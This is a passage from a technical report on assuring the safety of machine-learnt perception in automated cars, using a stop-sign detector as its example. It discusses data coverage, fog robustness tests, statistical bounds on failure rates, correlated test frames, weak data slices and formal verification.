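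The developers have in effect changed the balance requirement, because after the merger a deer warning no longer has as many samples as a stop sign. This probably does little harm to a stop-sign detector, but the safety case should give the reason for the change. Data with equal class sizes can also be unbalanced in other ways. In another example from Hawkins and colleagues, 93.6% of the patients in the training data for a model that detects acute kidney failure were male.

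Completeness is the most demanding property. The six features have 1,728 combinations, and Paterson and colleagues want the features to be present for all classes. A similar example in the 2021 guidance has 43 classes of road sign. With that many classes, covering every combination for every class would take at least 74,304 images. A single image for each is also too few to measure performance, since recall for that combination can only be 0% or 100%.

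The report on heavy rain concerns a single feature, which is much easier to cover than combinations of features. Four well-chosen images can include every level of all six features but only four of the 1,728 combinations. The developers have to count combinations to support the requirement as worded.

Counting only viable combinations reduces the number, but someone has to decide which ones to exclude. For example, darkness rules out glare from a low sun but not from headlights. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center propose a systematic way to decide in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*. They remove a combination only if it is provably impossible or not critical to safety, keep all doubtful ones, and require at least one data point for each that remains. For a system that prevents mid-air collisions,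 this reduced the space by roughly 60%. A similar reduction would leave about 700 combinations for the stop-sign detector, though road conditions may not allow one. Stefani and colleagues also caution that covering a combination does not guarantee that the system will behave correctly in it.

The order of the checks also matters. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) recommends checking that the data are representative before checking combinations, because any new data change the mix. If the stop-sign developers leave out speed-limit signs to improve balance, they may lose the only image of some combination, and adding rainy images may make the data less balanced. They therefore need to repeat all four checks on the final data.

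### Choosing a model and trying to break it

In the fourth stage, the developers train candidate models and record their decisions in the development log. For the stop-sign detector, they choose YOLO, a widely used type of object detector, and start from an autonomous truck's model, reasoning that cars and trucks encounter similar scenes. The log is the only evidence for the three claims that the type of model, its parameters and the development process are appropriate, so its value depends on the reasons it records. A comparison with a model trained from scratch would justify reusing the truck model better than the similarity of the scenes alone.

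Many candidate models pass the internal test. The developers plot missed signs against phantom signs and look for models that no other candidate beats on both counts. Usually several qualify, so the developers have to decide how much worse a missed sign is than a phantom one. A missed sign can lead to a crash in a junction, and a phantom sign to a low-speed rear-end collision. These harms are hard to compare on one scale, so the choice is a safety judgement even though it takes place during development.

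The fifth stage tests the chosen model on the verification data. Hawkins and colleagues want the people who collect this data to test models "to breaking point" and look for realistic ways they could fail. One example is a vehicle approaching on the wrong side of an icy road, in fog and rain. This scene is within the operating domain but will rarely appear in ordinary driving data.

They give a further reason to hide these images from the developers. If a model fails on a particular picture of a half-hidden sign, the developers can train on that picture until the model gets it right, but the new model may still miss other half-hidden signs. How far to separate the two sides depends on how critical the component is. Some projects may need only separate data sets, while others may need separate teams or even separate organisations.

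A score on deliberately difficult data is not an estimate of performance on the road. Suppose a detector finds the sign in 97% of clear frames and 80% of foggy ones. If 10% of frames on the road are foggy, it finds the sign in 95.3% of frames overall and satisfies SR1. On a verification set that is half fog, it finds the sign in 88.5% and appears to fail it. The developer therefore needs a separate result for each condition and an estimate of how often each occurs on the road.

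The two versions of AMLAS differ on how much the verification data must cover. Hawkins and colleagues require evidence that clearly covers the relevant conditions and their combinations. Paterson and colleagues say that the verification data need not be complete, since complete coverage is probably impossible for most real systems. Their position is more realistic, but it leaves part of MLR2 untested, because MLR2 applies to the whole table of conditions. The document that justifies the verification data (AA) then has to explain why the untested combinations are unlikely to be worse than the tested ones.

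### What a fog level of 0.5 means on the road

Fog is a particular problem for the sensors in the stop-sign example. Paterson and colleagues want to show that the detector is no worse at spotting stop signs in fog than a highly competent human driver. They propose a test with DeepCert, a tool that Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *DeepCert*. It adds artificial haze to each pixel of an image:

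new colour = (1 − ε) × old colour + ε × fog colour

At ε = 0 the image is unchanged, and at ε = 1 it is a single solid colour. For each image, the tool searches for the haze level ε at which the model's answer becomes wrong. It starts at 0.5 and keeps halving the range until it is less than 0.002 wide. Combining the results for many images gives a curve of performance against haze. In an illustrative curve for the stop-sign detector, mean average precision falls below 0.90 when ε exceeds 0.5. Paterson and colleagues conclude that the developers may argue they have met the robustness requirement if the fog expected in normal operation is below 0.5.

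Whether it is more depends on what 0.5 means in metres. *DeepCert* calls ε only a proxy for haze density, but a standard optical model allows a rough conversion. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026) use this model in *FogDrive*, a synthetic driving data set. The share of light that reaches the camera from an object at distance d is t = exp(−βd), where β measures fog density. Visibility is the distance at which t falls to 5%, or about 3/β. The model's mixing formula is the same as DeepCert's, with ε = 1 − t.

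For a sign 80 metres away, ε = 0.5 gives β ≈ 0.0087 per metre and a visibility of about 350 metres. According to *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026), fog officially means a visibility below one kilometre, so this is fog, though fairly thin. The lightest fog in *FogDrive* has a visibility of about 165 metres. At that density, ε for a sign 80 metres away is 0.76, and it drops to 0.5 only when the car is within 39 metres. If the illustrative threshold were real, the detector could therefore fail in light fog at the distance SR1 specifies.

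The conversion is approximate, because real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, while DeepCert applies the same haze to the whole image. Still, a developer has to attempt such a conversion before claiming that 0.5 is enough. The levels "low", "medium" and "high" in the table of conditions need a similar conversion. To support the comparison with a competent driver, someone also has to test drivers on the same scenes, which the example does not include.

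The published DeepCert experiments also involved an easier task, in which the models classified 32-by-32-pixel pictures of seven speed-limit signs and did not have to find a sign in a street scene. The results do support testing in haze, because the model with the highest accuracy on clear pictures (98.8%) fell behind another when the haze level ε exceeded about 0.7. DeepCert can also use formal verification to prove that a model's answer stays correct at every haze level up to a limit, but the team did this for only 30 images with two small models.

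### Deployment before and after the revision

The largest changes between the 2021 and 2025 versions of AMLAS are in the sixth stage. Several artefact letters now refer to different documents, so a safety case that cites "artefact HH" has to name the version it uses.

| Letter | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DD | Erroneous behaviour log | Deployment assumptions log |
| EE | Operational scenarios | Deployment platform specification |
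| FF | Integration testing results | Deployment validation report |
| GG | Blank argument pattern | Integration test plan |
| HH | Completed argument | Integration testing results |
| II | Not used | Blank argument pattern |
| JJ | Not used | Completed argument |

In 2021, Hawkins and colleagues organised deployment around the errors a model could make. The developers predict wrong inputs and outputs, record them in the erroneous behaviour log and design the system to cope with them. For example, a detector may briefly lose a pedestrian who walks behind an obstacle. Since the pedestrian cannot have vanished, the system can ignore a gap of a few frames. The developers then test the whole system in operational scenarios, such as changing lanes on a motorway or stopping at a red light. The argument pattern has separate claims that the system monitors itself for the predicted errors and that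 it responds to them acceptably.

In the 2025 version, the developers instead start by recording their assumptions about the hardware, sensors, software libraries and inputs the model will receive. They check the actual platform against this log, then write a test plan, in which they justify why the tests are sufficient, and carry it out.

The stop-sign example shows why the platform check is useful. The car's computer is the one the developers planned for, but it needs TensorFlow Lite, a lighter version of the software library they used to train the model. Converting the model to TensorFlow Lite stores its parameters with less precision, which may reduce its performance. The developers therefore repeat the verification tests on the car's hardware to show that the detector still satisfies SR1, SR2 and SR3. A developer who followed only the 2021 guidance might miss this problem, because it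 mainly covers whether the hardware is powerful enough.

Paterson and colleagues still discuss monitoring and recovery, such as switching to another component when the model performs badly, but the 2025 version no longer includes an artefact that records the predicted errors. The stop-sign developers know that their detector struggles in fog, and the engineers who write the braking software need that information. A team that uses the 2025 version would do well to keep an erroneous behaviour log too.

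Neither version does much to show that the evidence stays valid over the years. The 2025 pattern includes a claim that a process throughout the system's life will manage any violated assumptions, but it attaches only the assumptions log as context and has no evidence below the claim. Paterson and colleagues call for monitoring the model's performance against its safety requirements while it is in use, and say that how to develop such monitoring is an open question. A car cannot measure its own miss rate directly, because nobody labels the frames as it drives. Hawkins and colleagues suggest indirect signs, such as inputs that differ statistically from the training data or low confidence in the model's output. A developer who uses these signs still has to decide how large a difference should trigger new tests, and what the car should do in the meantime.

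## Measuring how often the component fails

The verification results in an AMLAS safety case are scores on a chosen set of images, but the engineers who design the braking need to know how often the detector will fail on the road. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*, recommend setting a target failure probability for learnt components, although safety standards set such targets for whole safety functions, not for the software inside them. Some faults will very likely remain in any trained model. Although the model normally gives the same output every time it receives the same image, testers can estimate how often the inputs it receives in use will trigger those faults.

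### A contract and a failure rate

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, starts from a contract. Whenever an input satisfies certain assumptions, the output must satisfy certain guarantees:

for every i in I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

| Symbol | Meaning | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| I | All inputs that could occur | Every possible camera frame |
| i | One input | One frame |
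| A(i) | The input satisfies the assumptions | The frame comes from the operational design domain and shows a stop sign within 80 metres |
| M(i) | The output of the learnt component, including any filtering after the model | The list of detected signs |
| G(i, M(i)) | The output satisfies the guarantees | The list includes the stop sign |
| P(i) | The probability that the input occurs in use | How often such a frame occurs on the road |
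| AC | The acceptance criterion | 0.95 |

A single missed sign breaks this contract, and nobody can check every possible frame anyway. Burton therefore follows ISO 21448 and asks only for a high enough probability of meeting the guarantees:

(sum of P(i) over inputs that satisfy A and G) / (sum of P(i) over inputs that satisfy A) ≥ AC

The left side is the probability that the component meets its guarantees when the assumptions hold. It excludes frames without a stop sign, so false detections in those frames need a separate contract.

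Nobody has a complete list of the values P(i) for a public road. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) explains this problem using the operational profile, a software engineering term for the probability distribution over the inputs that software receives in use. An operational design domain lists the permitted conditions but not how often each occurs. The profile can also differ between users, and *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) applies this idea to chatbots.

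A failure rate is hardest to measure when the failures depend on a rare condition. A detector might find every stop sign except those with the low sun directly behind them. If the sun is there on one approach in 1,000, the car misses 0.1% of signs, and if it is there on one in 10,000, the car misses 0.01%. At the higher rate, a test drive past 2,000 signs would include two such approaches on average, but it would have a 14% chance of including none. The developers might not know that they should count how often the low sun occurs.

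In practice, testers replace the probability with a measured failure rate λ:

λ = (test inputs that satisfy A but violate G) / (test inputs that satisfy A)

The component passes if 1 − λ > AC. (Burton reuses the letter I here for the measured inputs, although they are only a sample.) The formula weights all test inputs equally, so testers have to choose inputs in roughly the proportions that occur on the road. This rules out AMLAS's verification data, which is deliberately difficult. Burton treats this direct measurement as one of four categories of evidence and expects that it will typically not be enough by itself.

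Covering every listed condition doesn't supply the missing probabilities either. Zhao and colleagues point out that the remaining risk is still unknown after a team reaches 100% on a coverage measure. They cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A team could fix dozens of such faults and hardly improve safety if it missed one that often causes failures.

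### How many failure-free tests a bound needs

Let p be the probability that the component fails one test. If the tests are independent and the testers draw them at random from the conditions of use, the component passes all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers want enough tests that a component with an unacceptable p would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect result:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

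n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is −2.996 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. So n tests without a failure support a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure probability. A bound of one in 10,000 takes 29,956 tests, or roughly 30,000. For 99.99% confidence, the 3 becomes 9.2, and the same bound takes about 92,000 tests.

The 95% describes the test procedure, not the probability that the component is good enough. To calculate that probability, an assessor also needs a prior, which sets out how plausible each failure rate was before the test.

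Each failure during testing raises the number of tests needed for the same bound, to about 47,000 with one failure, 63,000 with two, and 170,000 with ten. If the developers retrain the model on a failed case, they have to restart the count, because the earlier results belong to a different model. The detector in the earlier recall example missed 10 of 200 frames, so its measured miss rate is 5%, but the 95% upper bound is about 8%.

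These numbers are manageable for a requirement on one component, but hopelessly large for showing directly that a car's perception causes fewer deaths than human drivers do. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, calculated the amount of data needed in Germany, where about one person died per 250 million kilometres driven in 2019. Their best case uses one labelled frame for every 10 metres driven, requires the car to be ten times as safe as a human, and allots half of the acceptable risk to perception. Testers would then need 1.5 trillion frames without a fatal error, and labelling them would cost about 1.2 trillion euros, a third of Germany's gross domestic product that year. Gottschalk and colleagues say that several of the inputs are guesses, but even a thousandth of that number of frames would be a very large labelling project.

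### Frames that fail together

The derivation multiplies probabilities, which is only valid if the tests are independent, and frames from a moving car are not. Suppose a detector misses 5% of frames, and the decision software overlooks a stop sign only if the detector misses it in ten frames in a row. If the misses are independent, all ten frames fail with probability 0.05¹⁰, or about once in 10 trillion trials. If the frames are perfectly correlated, all ten fail whenever the first one does, which is 5% of the time.

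Real frames lie somewhere in between, and a shared cause can make the detector miss them all far more often than it would if the misses were independent. Suppose it rains 10% of the time, and the detector misses 41% of frames in rain and 1% in dry weather. The average is still 5%. Even if the misses are independent within each kind of weather, the detector misses all ten frames about once in 75,000 trials, which is more than 100 million times as often as if every miss were independent at the 5% rate.

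Crashes usually result from a sequence of errors, but tests of a model count errors in single frames. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) therefore build a safety argument around hazardous patterns of errors, such as missing a vehicle within 20 metres in at least 30% of the frames of a manoeuvre. They then bound how often each pattern occurs under each condition, such as rain, and how often that condition occurs. They observe that the earlier templates by Bloomfield and colleagues do not connect the claim about crashes with the claim about traffic lights.

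Correlation also reduces the value of a large test set. At 50 km/h, the camera captures each sign about 170 times, so 30,000 frames can come from as few as 176 signs. Gottschalk and colleagues assume that little correlation is left after 10 metres of driving, which would give eight useful frames per sign. But a branch in front of a sign may cause misses throughout the approach. The safe course is to count signs instead of frames, and 176 signs without a miss support an upper bound on the miss rate no lower than 1.7%. Correlation affects trackers too, which follow an object from frame to frame. According to *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019), the standard tracking model treats detections at successive moments as independent, although they are highly correlated.

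Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show what correlation does to failure-free testing. Their model has a second parameter, r, the probability that a failure follows a failure. The probability of passing all n tests is then

(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − r)p / (1 − p))ⁿ⁻¹

If r equals p, the tests are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in 10,000, a component then passes all of 30,000 tests about 5% of the time. If r is 0.9, it passes them all 74% of the time, and the testers need ten times as many tests to bring that down to 5%. If r is 1, it passes every test 99.99% of the time, however many they run.

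Assessors rarely know r, so Salako and Zhao also work out what happens when assessors are unsure of it. In their example, three assessors start out between 60% and 83% confident that a system fails at most once in 10,000 demands, a target once used for a protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear plant. Each allows a 5% chance that the results are positively correlated. Salako and Zhao deliberately make the calculation pessimistic by assigning this chance to systems that miss the target. As failure-free tests accumulate, confidence that the system meets the target rises at first, then falls towards zero. A system with any faults at all is unlikely to pass a very long run of independent tests, so eventually the best explanation is that the results are correlated. The tests may all be easy, for example, or the software that checks the answers may be overlooking failures.

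An assessor can avoid much of this worst case by investigating those explanations. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), by the same two researchers, finds that in some situations a system with a few failures earns more confidence than one with none, because isolated failures are a sign that the results do not simply repeat each other.

Developers sometimes hope that a second detector will reduce the testing they need. If two detectors each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 cases, and a team can test each against the 1% target with fewer than 400 cases. But Gottschalk and colleagues found correlations near 0.60 between the errors of image classifiers, even when they kept the training data, design and training separate. With that correlation, two detectors with 1% failure rates would fail together 0.6% of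 the time, or 60 times as often as if their failures were independent. The study used small academic data sets, so the correlation may differ for road scenes. Using different types of sensor reduced the correlation more, but not enough to achieve the full saving in test data.

### Estimating failures region by region

The calculations so far treat the model as a black box and use each test image once. Dong and colleagues try to get more information from the same data by also testing small variations of each input. Their reliability model estimates the probability that a classifier gets a random input wrong. They demonstrate it on a toy problem set by Siemens Mobility, in which a classifier sorts points in a square with sides of length 1 into two classes. The reliability model has four steps.

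1. *Partition the input space.* They measure the smallest distance between two points with different labels, 0.004013, and divide the square into cells slightly narrower than that. This gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells, and all the points in a cell should share one true label.
2. *Estimate the operational profile.* They replace each data point with a small smooth hump and add up the humps. The height of the total over a cell gives wᵢ, the probability that the next input falls in that cell.
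3. *Estimate local failures.* They draw random points in each cell and count how many the model gets wrong. This gives pᵢ, the failure probability within the cell. If a cell contains data points with both labels, they set pᵢ to 1 to be cautious.
4. *Assemble the claim.* The overall failure probability is the weighted sum w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ, where m is the number of cells. They also combine the uncertainties of the estimates into an upper bound.

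The resulting failure probability is 0.4891%, with a 97.5% upper bound of 0.4899%. An unweighted average over the cells would give 0.298%. The weighted figure is higher because most errors occur near the border between the two classes, where inputs are also most common.

Yet the ordinary test error of the same model is 1.80%, almost four times the estimate. If the test points also come from the operational profile, the test error estimates the same probability, and a safety case would have to explain the difference. One possible cause is that Dong and colleagues take the model's most common answer as the truth in cells that contain no data. If the model is wrong throughout such a cell, the method counts it as correct.

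The upper bound also looks too low. Dong and colleagues list a variance of 0.000004 for the estimate. If that number is a variance, their formula gives an upper bound of about 0.88%. The published bound follows only if the number is a standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance.

The method depends on seven assumptions, which Dong and colleagues state openly. Each can fail for road signs.

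| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Inputs with different labels lie some minimum distance apart, and the data reveal that distance | A labelling mistake gives two nearly identical frames different labels |
| The data represent the conditions of use | The developers collected equal numbers of every sign |
| All inputs in a cell share one true label | The estimate of the minimum distance is too large |
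| The model beats random guessing in every cell | The model consistently misses signs with the low sun behind them |
| All inputs within a cell are equally likely | Daylight produces some variations more often than others |
| The estimates for the cells are independent | One data set supplies the weights for all the cells |
| For images, most of the uncertainty comes from sampling the regions | The estimate of the operational profile is itself poor |

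The fourth assumption is the most worrying for safety, because a safety case has to find any condition under which the component consistently fails. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong when regions of consistent failure exist, and suggest paying people to label more inputs there.

Images need a further approximation, since the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Dong and colleagues train a second network to compress each image into a few numbers (8 for handwritten digits, 16 for small colour photographs) and estimate the operational profile from those. They then test a random sample of regions around real images. They apply this version to a simulated underwater vehicle that looks for six kinds of object, such as pipes and oil barrels, and to a real ground robot that recognises five traffic signs. They report the failure estimates for both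 vehicles only as curves. Training the ground robot's model to resist small disturbances lowered its mean average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and Dong and colleagues conclude that such a large loss can make the model less reliable overall.

### Evidence about where the component is used

All these estimates apply only while the car stays within the conditions of the test. Kläs and colleagues also account for the possibility that it leaves those conditions. In their example, a component must recognise stop signs on public streets in Germany. They require 99.99% confidence that the probability of it missing a sign without giving a warning is at most 0.002. If testing is the only evidence, the component must miss fewer than 149 signs in 100,000 images.

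Now let s be the probability that an input lies outside the intended scope, perhaps because the car has crossed into France or the authorities have redesigned the sign. No test set can represent everything outside the scope, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the component always fails there. If t is the upper bound on the miss rate from testing, then

failure probability ≤ t(1 − s) + s

They assume that data on where cars drive and how often signs change give s = 0.0005. This is a quarter of the 0.002 target, so t must fall to 0.0015. If s reached 0.002, even a perfect test result would not be enough.

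Detection during operation can win back some of this margin. Let d be the share of misses that the component itself flags as doubtful, and g the share of out-of-scope inputs that it recognises:

failure probability ≤ t(1 − s − d) + s(1 − g)

Strictly, the first factor should be (1 − s)(1 − d), but the difference here is tiny. In the example, the component flags 85 of about 200 misses, or 42.5%, but the developers may claim only 30% at 99.99% confidence. Half of the out-of-scope cases involve a car outside Germany, and satellite positioning catches 99% of those, so g is 0.495.

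The labels in the test data also contain errors. Kläs and colleagues assume that one image in 1,000 has a wrong label and, to be safe, that each wrong label hides a miss. This lowers every limit by 0.001.

| Evidence taken into account | Highest permitted t, perfect labels | Highest permitted t, 0.1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Testing only | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Also the chance of leaving the scope | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
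| Also warnings about doubtful outputs | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| Also satellite positioning | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

Label errors matter as much as anything else in the table. With testing only, they reduce the permitted number of misses from 148 to 63. A developer choosing between collecting more images and checking existing labels may do better to check the labels.

A real project could easily repeat a flaw in this example. A detector that misses 200 signs in 100,000 images has an upper bound of about 0.0026 on its miss rate, which exceeds even the loosest limit in the table. A detector good enough to pass would miss fewer signs, so the developers would have less evidence about how many misses the warnings catch.

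The value of s is also much less certain than the other values because it depends partly on expert judgement. Kläs and colleagues are cautious about claiming credit for g. They recommend advanced detectors of unfamiliar inputs as a last line of defence but leave them out of the calculation because nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the scope. The calculation also doesn't yet cover correlated images, which they call a threat to the validity of test data. If the 100,000 images came from continuous video, they might show fewer than 600 different signs.

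### A separate estimate for each situation

Newer work focuses more on the differences between conditions. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) give a component a separate contract for each situation, such as fog at dawn or clear daylight. They combine the results according to how often each situation occurs, much as Dong and colleagues weight their cells. An engineer can recognise "fog at dawn" more easily than a numbered cell. They designed the method for data from cars in use and tested it on a public collection of driving images.

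| Situation | People detected | People missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The uncertainty is 2/(N + 2), where N is the number of people in the images, so it shrinks as evidence accumulates. The estimated recall starts at 0.5 and moves towards the measured value, which prevents extreme estimates from tiny samples. For example, the data contain only one truck in fog at night, which the detector missed, and the estimated recall is 0.33 instead of zero.

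The combined estimate for people is also 0.653, but it has 21 times as much uncertainty as the pooled figure for all images. The extra uncertainty comes from situations with little data and from not knowing exactly how often each situation occurs. If a safety case reports only the pooled figure, it leaves out both sources of uncertainty.

The detector very probably has a real weakness in fog. If its true recall in fog at dawn were 0.65, the chance of detecting five or fewer of 22 people would be below one in 10,000. Herd and colleagues instead place fog at dawn among the situations that need more testing, on the grounds that recall looks adequate but the uncertainty is high.

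That calculation again treats the 22 people as independent, as the method does for observations within each situation. If a dozen of them were on the same foggy street, the evidence would be much weaker. Defining situations more narrowly would make independence more plausible but leave fewer observations in each. With the 1,728 combinations from the stop-sign example, 100,000 images would average only 58 per combination, and 58 images with no misses can only bound the miss rate at 5%.

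## Finding and containing the model's weaknesses

A developer may know that a detector misses 2% of pedestrians without knowing which ones. Scattered misses on single frames usually do little harm, but if the detector misses everyone in a dark coat at night, the car may never brake for such a person. Developers therefore need evidence about what causes the errors as well as how often they occur.

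### From a gap in the data to an unsafe action

Burton traces failures through a causal chain, adapted from a general model of how faults spread in computer systems. In the dark-coat example, the chain has five links:

1. *Cause.* The training data contain few people in dark coats at night.
2. *Insufficiency.* The model has not learnt to tell a dark coat from a dark background.
3. *Triggering condition.* A person in a dark coat steps into the road at night.
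4. *Wrong output.* The model reports no pedestrian for many frames in a row.
5. *Unsafe action.* The software that processes the model's output does not correct the error, and the car drives on.

Developers can break this chain by collecting more night images, checking the camera against radar, or making the car drive more slowly in the dark. Burton sorts the evidence into four categories.

| Category | Example | What it contributes |
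|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement of the failure rate | The share of pedestrians missed in a representative test | An overall estimate, which includes failures that nobody predicted |
| Evaluation of insufficiencies | The miss rate for dark clothing at night | Where and why errors occur, and whether they come in long runs |
| Operation-time measures | A radar check that finds people the camera missed | The share of remaining errors that the system catches |
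| Design-time measures | More night images, or a different type of model | A reason to expect fewer errors, which new measurements have to confirm |

Burton expresses the effect of operation-time measures as diagnostic coverage, the share of a given type of error that they detect. If a camera misses 1% of pedestrians and a radar check catches 90% of those misses, 0.1% of pedestrians remain undetected. The developer has to show the coverage separately for each type of error. In Burton's example analysis of a pedestrian detector, a comparison with other sensors can catch missed pedestrians, but no operation-time measure exists for objects that the model misclassifies, so the design has to prevent those errors.

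The analysis gives a metric for most of the measures but no target values. Even if a component meets all its targets, someone still has to infer that its overall failure rate is acceptable. Burton calls this step a "leap of faith" and wants the evidence to make it as small as possible. If it is still too large, the developer may have to restrict where and when the car can drive.

### Weak slices behind a good average

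Five techniques can supply evidence about insufficiencies.

| Technique | A claim it can support | What it leaves open | Limit on the model's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on slices of data | The detector finds 95% of pedestrians at night | Conditions that nobody has looked for | None in practice; labelled images run out first |
| Tests with natural disturbances | Performance stays above a threshold up to a given fog density | Whether artificial fog has the same effect as real fog | None in practice |
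| Formal verification | No tiny change to this image alters the answer | Other images and larger changes | Severe, but it depends on the property |
| Calibration of confidence | About 80% of detections with a confidence of 0.8 are correct | Objects that the model does not report at all | None in practice |
| Checks on explanations | The detector relied on the sign itself in these images | How often the detector fails | Small; the tester needs access to the model's internals |

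A slice is a set of test images that share a property. A model can have a low average error rate and still be wrong on most of a slice. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) gives an example. A standard image classifier was wrong on about 5.6% of some 200,000 photographs of celebrities, but an automatic search tool, Spotlight, found a slice of 4,050 photographs on which it was wrong 92% of the time. This slice held 2% of the photographs and a third of the errors.

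Spotlight does not describe what the photographs in a slice have in common, so a developer would not know what kind of data to collect. The 2025 work instead searches along dimensions that people choose in advance, such as a person's age. This makes the results easier to act on, but the search can miss a weakness along a dimension that nobody chose. Any automatic search also picks the worst of many candidate slices, and some of these will look weak by chance, so a developer should confirm each slice it picks on new images.

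Slices by type of object matter too. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes only and tested them on real images of bad weather and night. These are the results for one of them, YOLO11m:

| Condition | Pedestrians in the test | mAP over four classes | Recall for pedestrians | Calibration error |
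|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 4,242 | 0.68 | 55% | 0.021 |
| Fog | 238 | 0.69 | 45% | 0.019 |
| Rain | 1,826 | 0.52 | 42% | 0.016 |
| Snow | 778 | 0.52 | 47% | 0.016 |
| Night | 829 | 0.32 | 36% | 0.014 |

The detector finds 55% of pedestrians in clear weather and 45% in fog. Mahin and colleagues report that fog does not degrade its performance, because its mAP is slightly higher in fog than in clear weather. Higher scores for buses and trucks offset the drop for pedestrians, and the average gives the 23 buses in the fog images as much weight as the 238 pedestrians.

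The clear images come from a different data set than the others, so differences in streets, vehicles and cameras may explain part of the drop. To isolate the effect of the weather, a tester would need images of the same streets in both conditions.

### Real and artificial weather

Real images of bad weather are scarce. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) mentions one data set, Foggy Driving, with only 101 images. Many developers therefore add artificial weather to clear images, as in the fog test for stop signs. A tester can then vary the fog without changing the rest of the scene, but has to show that the artificial fog is realistic enough.

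*CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for software that counts people in crowds, checks its artificial rain and snow against real photographs. For each type of weather, two statistics of appearance must fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles for real photographs. As *CrowdCC* acknowledges, this similarity does not show that models respond to artificial weather as they do to real weather. Testing several models in both and comparing how much accuracy each one loses would provide better evidence.

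Testers also have to choose between relative and absolute measures. Mahin and colleagues divide a detector's average mAP in the four difficult conditions by its mAP in clear weather. On this index, the older detector Faster R-CNN is the most robust of the five, with 0.80 against 0.75 for YOLO11m. However, YOLO11m has the higher mAP in all four conditions. Faster R-CNN loses a smaller share because its mAP in clear weather is lower. A safety requirement should therefore set an absolute level for each condition, at the confidence cut-off the car will use. According to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, research on robust detectors seldom reports results at such a cut-off.

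### What formal verification can prove

A test checks one input at a time, while formal verification covers every input in a region. The property that researchers study most is local robustness. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, define it for an image x₀ that belongs to class c:

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, the model assigns class c to x

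Usually this means no pixel value may change by more than ε. For a 32-by-32-pixel colour image, changing each value by at most one brightness step already allows up to 3³⁰⁷² different images, a number with 1,466 digits.

Verifiers handle so many images by calculating with ranges. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, which both lie between −2 and 2, and the next layer adds them. A simple verifier treats y₁ and y₂ as independent, so it calculates that their sum lies between −4 and 4. But the sum is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. Better verifiers track how values like y₁ and y₂ depend on the same inputs.

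If the ranges show that the right class always gets the highest score, the verifier has proved the property. If the ranges are too wide to show this, an incomplete verifier stops without an answer. A complete verifier splits the region into smaller pieces and repeats the calculation until it finds a proof or a counterexample, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compared 13 verifiers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, achieved the following results on five of the benchmarks:

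| Task | Size | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying everyday images (VGG-16) | 138 million parameters | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifying small images with transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Detecting objects (simplified YOLO) | Images of 52 by 52 pixels | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Classifying traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifying indoor objects as the camera moves | 0.5 to 7.4 million parameters | 93 | 6 | 1 |

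The number of parameters is a poor guide to what a verifier can handle. Some properties for VGG-16 allow only a single pixel to change, which makes the proof much easier. The transformers are much smaller, but their calculations are harder to bound.

None of these results comes close to a guarantee for a car. The object detector takes 8,112 numbers as input, while a high-definition frame has 6.2 million. A proof for the detector means that at least one box still identifies the object, so it doesn't rule out detections of objects that aren't there. The camera in the indoor task moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. In the traffic-sign task, no verifier proved any property, but the 36 counterexamples are useful evidence of a weakness.

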